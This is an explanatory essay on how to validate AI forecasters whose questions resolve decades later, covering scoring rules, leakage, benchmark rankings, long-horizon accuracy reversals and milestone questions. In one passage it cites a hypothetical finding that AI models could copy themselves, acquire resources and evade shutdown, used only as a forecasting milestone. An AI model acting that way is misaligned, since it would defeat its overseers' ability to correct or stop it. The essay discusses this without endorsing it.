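# Validating machine forecasters on questions that resolve too late to score

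## What a substitute for the real outcome has to show

A machine forecaster is a language model, or a system built around one, that gives probabilities for future events. Most of the questions people put to such systems resolve within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter or whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by March. But suppose a planner in a foreign ministry asks a model in 2026 how likely it is that at least one more country will test a nuclear weapon by the end of 2045, and the model gives a probability of 35%. She has to decide this year how far to rely on that number. Unless another country tests a weapon sooner, nobody will know the answer until the end of 2045, long after the developer has retired the model.

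A forecasting question resolves when events settle its answer. The planner's question is late-resolving, which means the outcome arrives only after someone has had to use the forecast or after the model has gone out of service. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard for testing a forecaster as asking it open questions, waiting for them to resolve and then scoring the answers. That test can't be done in time for a question about 2045, so any validation has to use something else in place of the outcome. A score based on that replacement is called a substitute score.

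### Scores, calibration and leakage

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If the planner's model says 35% and no further country tests a weapon, it scores (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1225. If another country does, it scores (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

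The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting its actual estimate. If it estimates the chance at q and reports p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not a proper score, because a forecaster that estimated the chance at 60% would do best to report 100%.

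For a forecast of a number, such as world population in 2045, the counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The forecaster gives a whole probability distribution, which implies a probability that the number will fall at or below any given threshold. The CRPS integrates the Brier score over all thresholds, and lower is again better.

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance happen. Calibration alone doesn't show much skill, because a forecaster who gives every country the average rate at which countries acquire nuclear weapons may be perfectly calibrated and have no idea which country will acquire them.

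With language models there is a further worry, about what the model already knows. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains nothing, and leakage is information about an outcome reaching a model that is supposed to be forecasting it. A test on old questions, as *Hindcast* (2026) puts it, pays a model for memory as readily as for foresight. Nor do published cutoffs settle the matter. Paleka and colleagues tried a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15, which officials had announced only a week before. (They concede that it may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October.)

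### The standing of machine forecasters on short questions

On questions that resolve within months, machine forecasters are now about as good as strong human ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie (p = 0.935), whereas in spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) compares models with superforecasters, who earned that name through outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

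Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the US intelligence program behind those tournaments wanted rapid feedback on accuracy, so it asked about events that would resolve soon and that its question-writers thought were between 10% and 90% likely. The superforecasters showed their skill on questions like these. A model that matches them on such questions has matched people whose skill at forecasting nineteen years ahead is mostly unknown.

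### Ranking, calibration and incentives

Validating a forecaster can mean testing any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. If the planner is choosing between two models, she needs to know which ranks higher on questions like hers (the ranking claim). If she already has a model, she needs to know whether the long-range events it gives a 35% chance happen about 35% of the time (the calibration claim). If she is funding the training of a new model or paying a panel of experts, she needs to know that the score in use rewards accuracy and not something that resembles it (the incentive claim).

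The ranking claim has some useful mathematics behind it. Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, study when a stand-in for the outcome leaves the order of two forecasters unchanged. For the Brier score the argument is short. If two forecasters say p₁ and p₂ and the outcome is y, the difference between their scores is

(p₁ − y)² − (p₂ − y)² = p₁² − p₂² − 2y(p₁ − p₂).

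The squares of y cancel, so the outcome enters only in a linear term. Replacing the outcome with a stand-in that has the same expected value, given everything known when the forecasts were made, therefore leaves the expected gap between the two forecasters unchanged. If the stand-in is also less noisy than the outcome, the comparison becomes more precise.

That gain can be large. Holzmann and Klar simulated daily market returns, so they knew which of four volatility models was correct. When they scored 1,000 daily forecasts against each day's squared return, a standard test could not distinguish the correct model from the other three, and the test statistics were all around 1 or lower. The statistics rose to between 3.5 and 4, significant at the 1% level, when they scored the same forecasts against a measure built from each day's five-minute returns.

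A substitute can in principle be a better measure of forecasts than the real outcome, provided it is right on average. Theory guarantees this in a simulated market, but nobody can check it for events in 2045, because checking would require the outcomes.

An invented example shows what goes wrong when the condition fails. In a large batch of questions, the event will happen 30% of the time. Model A forecasts 25% on every question and model B forecasts 5%. On real outcomes, A would beat B by an average of 0.06 in Brier score. If the average opinion of an expert panel replaces the outcomes and that average is 25%, the substitute still ranks A first, but it makes A look perfectly calibrated when A's forecasts are five points too low. If the panel's average is 10%, the substitute wrongly ranks B first. The ranking reverses whenever the midpoint between the two forecasts (15% here) lies between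 the true frequency and the substitute's average.

Even if the panel's errors cancel out over many questions, they still favor a model that errs in the same direction as the panel on the same questions. A model that copies the consensus can therefore look accurate.

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes surrogate scoring rules, which treat a signal built from all the forecasters' answers as a noisy reading of the outcome, estimate its error rates and correct the score for them. With enough forecasters and questions, and under assumptions that make the estimated error rates approach the true ones, the corrected score equals on average the score the real outcome would have given. For late-resolving questions, the score's validity depends mostly on those assumptions.

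The incentive claim requires more evidence, because the forecaster adapts to the score. If the panel says 10%, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 10%, even if it has excellent grounds for 30%. A substitute may therefore rank today's models correctly but stop doing so once a laboratory trains on it. Conversely, a bond that pays out on the 2045 outcome gives a human expert a reason to be honest today but can't be used to rank anyone until 2045.

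*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) surveys the experimental evidence, which is mixed. In one experiment, Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people's judgments of low-probability events against a proxy improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. In another, Court and colleagues asked people to predict the box-office revenues of Australian films and paid them more the closer they came to the median answer. The participants did better than random guessing, but they were much more accurate on other questions where the experimenters compared their estimates with the true figures. This is weak evidence against proxy scoring, because the questions differed and it is unclear how well participants understood the payment rule. Neither experiment much resembles a training run, which can push a model towards whatever the score rewards over many thousands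 of answers.

### The human record at ten years and more

A good record of long-range human forecasts would help show how far skill on short questions carries over to long ones, and whether calibration holds up. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such a record on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* largely explains why he found so little. The few systematic evaluations of forecasts ten or more years ahead all had serious flaws. He then commissioned a new evaluation, with a target of at least 400 forecasts, but could not learn much from that either.

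Vague wording is the first obstacle. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can now check. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but we can't tell how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Another from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The internet reached that point in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

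Even precisely worded forecasts could be hard to score. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the commissioned study could find no source with figures for exactly that year. Forecasters also rarely attached probabilities, which made their records hard to judge, since getting half of one's predictions right is a good result at 50% confidence but a dreadful one at 90%. There was seldom a simple baseline to show how hard the questions had been, and often nobody had planned to check the answers. Machine forecasters avoid some of these problems, because a model will give a probability for every question and a researcher can run a baseline on the same list, but the questions still take years to resolve.

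The most useful exception appeared after Muehlhauser's review. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. The last of these questions came due in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores. It compares the forecasters with two simple rules: always predict no change, and always give the rate at which such changes actually occurred, which nobody could have known at the time.

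| Brier score (lower is better) | Always "no change" | Always the true frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
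| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

This is better than many people expected, including Tetlock. In 2015 he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious. Sempere quotes that passage alongside the newer result in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. In 25-year forecasts, the proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%.

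The specialists' advantage on proliferation disappeared on borders, so the ranking from one topic did not hold on the other. On proliferation, specialists and generalists were almost equally well calibrated, with errors of 0.002 and 0.003 on a measure where 0 is perfect, but their overall Brier scores were 0.034 and 0.057. The specialists were better at telling the risky countries from the safe ones, a difference that a calibration test would not have shown.

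Still, the study provides only limited evidence. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent roughly a minute on each country. They gave probabilities in steps of ten points, and 65% of all answers were zero. The successes on nuclear status depend on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success.

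They also show how much luck can affect a ranking, even one based on real outcomes. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists at 13%. None were used, and over the 10- and 25-year questions together the specialists had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the answers as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the order reversed, with 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the generalists. Sempere makes a similar point about a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening. If that is the chance in each year, a forecaster who always says 0% has about a 36% chance of having a better record after fifty years than one who correctly says 2%.

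### What can stand in for the outcome

The planner therefore has little human precedent to rely on. She needs a substitute that is available well before 2045 and tracks the real outcome closely enough to support the claim she cares about. The candidates differ mainly in what they use in place of that outcome.

| Substitute | What stands in for the outcome | In the planner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Record on resolved questions | The outcomes of other, shorter questions | The model's Brier score on last year's geopolitical questions |
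| Milestone question | The outcome of an early-resolving question that should change the long-range forecast | Whether a particular country leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 2028 |
| Coherence test | The rules of probability | The chance of a test by 2035 must not exceed the chance by 2045 |
| The system's own later forecast | A probability from the same system at a later date | Its answer to the same question in 2028 |
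| Later expert panel | The panel's judgment | The probability that specialists settle on in 2030 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Other forecasters' forecasts | How closely the model predicts what a group of specialists will say |
| Backtest | The outcome of a past question, using only what was known at the time | A model trained on text up to 1997 answers Tetlock's questions about 2022 |
| Simulated world | The outcome inside a simulation | Forecasts of who builds a bomb in a simulated arms race |
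| Graded rationale | A judge's grade for the written reasoning behind the forecast | Whether the reasoning deals with the countries that have weapons programs |

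## Using the record on questions that have already resolved

The easiest substitute to obtain is the model's record on questions that have already resolved. The outcomes are real, so the planner doesn't have to trust a panel or a simulation, but they belong to other questions. What she can learn from them about 2045 depends on how she builds the record.

### Building the record

The questions should resemble hers in subject and in form. She is asking whether a rare event will happen at all before a deadline. A question about whether protests in Niger will exceed their recent average is also geopolitical, but answering it is mostly a matter of looking up a data series and judging how noisy it is. A closer match would ask whether a given country will expel nuclear inspectors by a given date. (Unlike the answer to a milestone question, the answer need not change her forecast for 2045.)

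The model should also answer without access to the outcome. If the planner can't wait for open questions to resolve, she can use ones that resolved after the model's release. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model's training data can include material from after its stated cutoff, but not from after its release.

Each question should come with several deadlines, since otherwise an apparent effect of how far off the deadline is may only reflect easier or harder questions. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) do this in *ForecastBench*, a public test of machine forecasters that they update continuously. For every question they generate from a data series, they ask for eight forecasts that differ only in the date, from 7 days to ten years ahead.

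The planner can then rank the models separately at each horizon, since an overall average can hide a change in their order. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained for the task scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones (higher is better), while GLM-5.3 scored 48.9 and 57.4. The trained model led overall, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked the weaker model for the long horizons.

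### How many questions the record needs

Suppose two models answer the same questions, and the difference between their Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√n. A test at the usual 5% significance level counts a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors out, which makes 2.80 in all. Setting δ = 2.80 × 0.2/√n and solving for n gives

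n = (2.80 × 0.2 / δ)².

For a difference of 0.01, this comes to 56², or about 3,100 questions. A difference of 0.02 takes about 780 questions, and one of 0.05 about 125.

A gap of 0.01 matters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated that models were improving on ForecastBench by about 0.016 a year, so a gap of 0.01 equalled more than seven months of progress. Many records are too small to reveal a gap of that size. ForecastBench gives new entrants a preliminary ranking once 225 of their questions have resolved, but a test on 225 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.037 or more.

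Comparing horizons takes even more questions. To detect a 0.01 change in one model's lead between two horizons, using separate questions for each, the planner would need about 6,300 questions at each horizon, because both averages contribute noise.

These figures also depend on the questions being independent, which questions about world affairs rarely are. For example, the questions might come in groups of 50, with each group depending on one event such as an election. If the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large, and the number of questions needed rises from 3,100 to about 18,500.

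### Leakage and extrapolation

Paleka and colleagues sort the hazards of such records into two groups, leakage and the difficulty of extrapolating from a benchmark result to real use.

Besides unreliable cutoff dates, the choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer had to be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed deductions of this kind. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

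Long-range questions are especially vulnerable to this. The planner's question could enter a test set in 2030 only if another country had already tested a weapon, so a model could use that pattern to answer "yes" without any information about proliferation.

Search tools also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to dates before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. One defense is to let the model search only a frozen copy of the web. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a benchmark by the company FutureSearch that does this for 1,907 resolved questions. A frozen copy keeps out later edits, but a search program trained on later text can still rank old pages by what turned out to matter.

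Even without leakage, a good score may not carry over to real use. Many benchmark questions come from prediction markets, where a model can find the human forecast and repeat it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the ForecastBench team's finding that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's forecast when the prompt included it. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, but the figure is the ForecastBench team's own. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026 and found none that had beaten the market price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring a model's edge over the crowd, so that copying gets no credit.

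A leaderboard can also reward gambling. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin decides whether a long series of flips will come up heads two-thirds of the time or one-third. An honest forecaster says 50% for every flip. One rival always says two-thirds, another always says one-third, and one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. Real questions also depend on hidden common causes, such as who wins an election. When many models compete, the winner may be the one that guessed right about a few large events. Testing over several separate periods helps, provided the forecasting dates change as well as the resolution dates.

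The mix of questions also matters. Karger and colleagues report that half of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench's bank came from one database of conflict and protest. Paleka and colleagues point out that all of those followed two templates about whether the number of events would rise. ForecastBench reduces the skew by drawing equal numbers from each source for every test, but this doesn't make the templates more like the planner's question.

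The Brier score itself can hide the skill the planner needs. Suppose a test has 50 questions with even odds and 50 about rare events, each with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly, but has no skill on the even-odds questions, averages 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the overall frequency of the rare events but lowers its score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15. It averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, although the planner would be better off with the first forecaster.

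### What ForecastBench's longer horizons show so far

Karger and colleagues ask only about events that have not yet happened, which rules out most leakage. They release a new set of 1,000 questions every two weeks. They generate some from data series such as exchange rates and protest counts, and take the rest from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

ForecastBench has no results yet for dataset questions three or more years ahead. Its first round was in mid-2024, so the three-year forecasts start to resolve in mid-2027, the five-year ones in 2029 and the ten-year ones in 2034. As of December 2026, the longest horizon with any outcomes is one year, and only for systems that entered at least a year ago.

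The prominent rankings rest on much shorter horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, places a system on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission, when only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts have come due. The preliminary ranking appears after about ten days and so depends on the 7-day forecasts. In July 2026 the institute reported that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary ranking, but that result covers only forecasts made a week ahead. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer machine forecasts.

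Market questions can run for longer. Until one resolves, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before. They justify this by arguing that crowds approach the truth as the resolution date nears. That is reasonable for a question closing next month, but for one closing in 2035 the crowd has hardly begun to approach the truth, and a model that repeats the consensus still gets an excellent provisional score.

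### When more capable models forecast worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that the order of models can reverse between horizons, which makes the lack of long-range outcomes a more serious problem. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on questions with numerical answers. Each model gave its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, and the researchers scored the resulting distribution with the CRPS. They measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many standard benchmarks, and calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy. The correlation is positive when more capable models forecast better.

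Their first test used a computer strategy game in which simulated civilizations grow, trade and fight. The correlation between model capability and forecasting performance was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. Someone choosing a model from the short-range results would have picked the most capable one, but more capable models tended to forecast worse at long range. The reversal appeared for quantities that often collapse, such as a civilization's treasury and territory. For the number of technologies, which can't fall, more capable models still did somewhat better at 210 turns.

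Merrill and colleagues suspected that the reversal required both accelerating growth and a risk that the growth would end abruptly. To test this, they generated 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention, between days 70 and 149, reduced transmission by 30% to 70%. The models saw 60 days of the rising phase as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. A control set had the same kind of sudden drop, but after linear growth. More capable models did worse on the epidemics but better on the linear series, so a sudden drop alone was not enough to produce the reversal. One appendix describes the control result as null, but no version of it shows more capable models doing worse.

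| Data | Forecast horizon | Correlation of capability with CRPS accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | 210 turns | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Artificial epidemics | 30–210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Linear control | up to 210 days | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| Measles, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
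| COVID-19, 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | 12–48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |

The measles data are the most persuasive of the real cases because Merrill and colleagues didn't select the series for severity. They used every usable season in every US state from 1928 until the vaccine arrived, 1,339 series in all. They picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because a break had already happened in them, so those results can't show how often models fail this way in practice. For measles, the models saw 12 weeks of cases from the late-summer low. More capable models were better two weeks ahead, had no advantage by eight weeks and were worse from twelve weeks on. But without the three models from the company Mistral, the 16-week correlation shrinks from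 −0.40 to −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The effect did not appear for influenza, as it should have if it came from disease data in general. The correlations were +0.14 on modern surveillance data and +0.22 on historical epidemics, and neither was significant. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to flu's milder growth, and they had specified accelerating growth as the trigger before they tested either disease. However, only seven models took part in the historical test, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

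### How one threshold hid the reversal

The problem was in the high percentiles of the forecasts. More capable models detected the growth more readily and raised their 90th percentiles accordingly, but kept their 10th percentiles about where weaker models put theirs. When the growth ended, the outcome was far below those 90th percentiles. For the quantities prone to collapse in the game, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest.

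This isn't overconfidence in the ordinary sense, because the more capable models gave wider distributions. Their upper percentiles were also better calibrated. At the longest horizon, outcomes in the game fell below the stated 90th percentile only 61% of the time on average, but the more capable models came closer to the correct 90%. Here the evidence for the calibration claim and for the ranking claim pointed in opposite directions.

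A Brier score at one threshold does not measure how far above the threshold a forecast goes. Suppose an outbreak ends with 400 cases. Model A gave a 90% probability to 400 cases and 10% to 1,200, while Model B gave 92% to 400 and 8% to 12,000. On the question of whether cases would exceed 1,000, A scores 0.10² = 0.01 and B scores 0.08² = 0.0064, so B has the better score, since lower is better. The CRPS adds up the same squared error over every threshold between 400 and the model's high value. A then scores 0.01 × 800 = 8 and B scores 0.0064 × 11,600 ≈ 74, which is much worse.

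The data showed a similar effect when Merrill and colleagues converted the numerical forecasts from the game into yes-or-no forecasts of whether the outcome would exceed the median. The correlation with capability was +0.50, compared with −0.51 for the CRPS on the same answers. For measles 16 weeks ahead, they tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and the Brier score favored more capable models at every one. They recommend either the CRPS or Brier scores at several thresholds in the upper tail, though their measles results suggest that those thresholds would have to be well above the ordinary range of outcomes.

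The CRPS has no upper limit, so a few absurd forecasts can determine a model's average. On the 16-week measles series, three of the models had average scores above 100,000 cases, while the Mistral models averaged around 400. Someone who cares about the typical forecast should also look at the median score, or at scores adjusted for the size of each outbreak.

### How far the reversal reaches

In a separate test, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the 70 and 405 billion parameter models, each before and after the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In forecasts of artificial epidemics 210 days ahead, post-training made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. This never happened on linear series without a crash. It also didn't happen on the epidemics at 16 days, so a short-range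 test of the same models on the same series would have missed this problem.

In most of the real-data tests, the models weren't told what the numbers represented. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, which suggests that some of the reversal would disappear in ordinary use. On hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference, although models asked directly about the episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilize them, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. Missing context is also unlikely to explain the game results, because the models received a detailed report on each civilization.

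An older type of bias also depends on the forecast horizon, even without a crash. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025; latest draft January 2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues tested models from around 2024 on series in which each value is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus random noise. The correct forecast s steps ahead is ρˢ times the latest value, so a recent high or low should soon stop mattering. The researchers calculated the ρ implied by each model's forecasts. For GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it was close to the true value one step ahead. Five steps ahead, it was too high for all three, as it is for people in the same experiment, and the error was largest when the true ρ was low.

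This bias can cause large errors. If the true ρ is 0.4, a forecaster should carry about 1% of the latest deviation forward five steps, but one that acts as though ρ were 0.8 carries 33%. Newer models may no longer have this bias, but the finding shows that a forecaster can be almost unbiased at the horizon where it is easy to check and biased a few steps later.

None of these experiments reaches nineteen years, and the longest real horizon is four. The measles reversal takes only three months, so the length of the horizon is probably less important than whether growth has time to break. A question about the size of a country's nuclear arsenal in 2045 fits the dangerous pattern better than the planner's yes-or-no question does. More capable models did better on the game's yes-or-no questions (+0.45). But *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which describes the game benchmark, gives average Brier scores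 between about 0.2 and 0.3, which suggests that most of those questions were close calls, unlike the rare event the planner is asking about.

### What a short record licenses, and which scores to use

With a large enough record, the planner can say which model is better on similar questions at the horizons the record covers. If one model's lead is steady from a week to a year, she has a reason to prefer it somewhat further out, but less reason if the lead is shrinking. She can reasonably reject a model that does worse than base rates. Rejecting the runner-up is harder to justify, because a model that trails at short range may lead at long range, as GLM-5.3 did on stock forecasts. She can't tell from a model's one-year record whether its 35% forecasts about 2045 will be right 35% of the time, because the size and direction of its errors may change with the horizon.

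For numerical questions, she should use the CRPS at every horizon and ask for percentiles beyond the 90th, where the damaging errors occur. ForecastBench has had only yes-or-no questions, but as of July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions that autumn.

The Brier score is a good starting point for yes-or-no questions, but rare events should be averaged separately and also scored with the logarithmic score. This score penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a country does test a weapon, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. That sensitivity also makes the logarithmic score vulnerable to mistakes in recording outcomes, since a single one can worsen a confident forecaster's average more than many good forecasts improve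 it. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the logarithmic score together with the Brier score and calibration.

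## Choosing milestone questions that resolve early

A record on last year's questions contains nothing about how the planner's own question is developing. For that she needs events that will happen, or fail to happen, within a few years and that should change the forecast for 2045. If a country that now accepts nuclear inspectors expels them by the end of 2028, for instance, a new nuclear test by 2045 becomes more likely. She can put that milestone question to a model today and score the answer in about two years. The procedure has five steps:

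1. Write the long-range question, L, precisely enough that a stranger could settle it.
2. List early events that should change the forecast of L. Each is a candidate milestone, M.
3. For each candidate, ask the forecaster for P(M), for P(L | M), which is the chance of L if M happens, and for P(L | not M), which is the chance of L if it doesn't.
4. Keep the candidates that would change the forecast of L the most on average.
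5. Record the final wording, the source that will settle M and all the probabilities before M can resolve.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to an even more distant question than the planner's, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then proposed events, usually for a series of dates, that would raise it a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. A team of writers turned the proposals into 75 questions, checking each draft for wording that would produce a "yes" when nothing important had happened or a "no" when something important had. Eight superforecasters then supplied the probabilities.

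Despite the 10% floor, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) illustrate the problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the chance of nuclear extinction, but it is so improbable that a forecaster can expect to learn almost nothing by watching for it. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would barely change the forecast. A useful milestone must be both uncertain and closely connected to L.

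### How much a milestone is worth

The probabilities from step 3 have to satisfy the identity

P(L) = P(M) P(L | M) + P(not M) P(L | not M).

To shorten the algebra, write m for P(M), a for P(L | M) and b for P(L | not M). Before M resolves, a forecaster expects a Brier score of P(L)(1 − P(L)) on the long-range question, which is also the variance of the outcome. Once M has resolved, it expects a(1 − a) if M happened and b(1 − b) if not. The expected improvement is

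ma² + (1 − m)b² − (ma + (1 − m)b)² = m(1 − m)(a − b)².

The right-hand side is the value of the milestone. The factor m(1 − m) is largest when M has a 50% chance of happening, and (a − b)² is largest when the forecast of L depends most strongly on M. Dividing the value by P(L)(1 − P(L)) gives the share of the variance of L that M explains.

Suppose M is the expulsion of the inspectors, and forecasters A and B agree on the chance of M and on the chance of L.

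| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| P(L given M) | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| P(L given not M) | 0.10 | 0.247 |
| P(L) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Value of M | 0.0384 | 0.00026 |
| Share of the variance of L | 20% | 0.14% |
| Brier score on M if it happens | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Brier score on M if it doesn't | 0.16 | 0.16 |

If the country expels the inspectors, A will raise its forecast of a test by 2045 to 50% and B will raise its to 28%. The planner will want to know which of them is right, but they have the same score on M. That score is evidence about how well they forecast expulsions, but not about whether expulsions lead to bombs, which she needs to know to choose between the 2045 forecasts.

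McCaslin and colleagues measure value with entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a yes-or-no question, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), is the expected logarithmic penalty for a forecaster who says p when p is the correct probability. The choice of measure hardly matters for A and B, since M removes about 18% of A's entropy and 0.12% of B's. It matters a great deal when L is very unlikely. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a group of skeptics who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%. They would raise it to 1% if independent evaluators found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but they gave that finding about a 1% chance by 2030. On those figures, the milestone explains 0.08% of the variance but removes 1.8% of the entropy. A planner should therefore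 choose the measure that matches the score she would use on L.

Interviewing experts did produce better milestones by the entropy measure. McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Across all resolution dates, their best question removed 6.3% of the uncertainty, and the best platform question removed 0.28%. These figures are the superforecasters' own estimates of how far they would change their minds, and nobody has yet checked whether the estimates are accurate.

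The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 in which 22 people, Karger's skeptics and a group of worried specialists, searched for questions that would narrow their disagreement by 2030. For a typical pair who disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, one of the best questions they found would close the gap by an expected 1.2 points only.

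### Why a correlated indicator can still mislead

Medical researchers have the same problem when it would take many years for enough patients in a trial to die or recover. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, which is an earlier sign that is correlated with the outcome. The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involved irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients who had them were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them, so doctors prescribed the drugs to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then gave either the drugs or a placebo to about 1,500 patients whose irregular heartbeats had already responded to treatment. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo.

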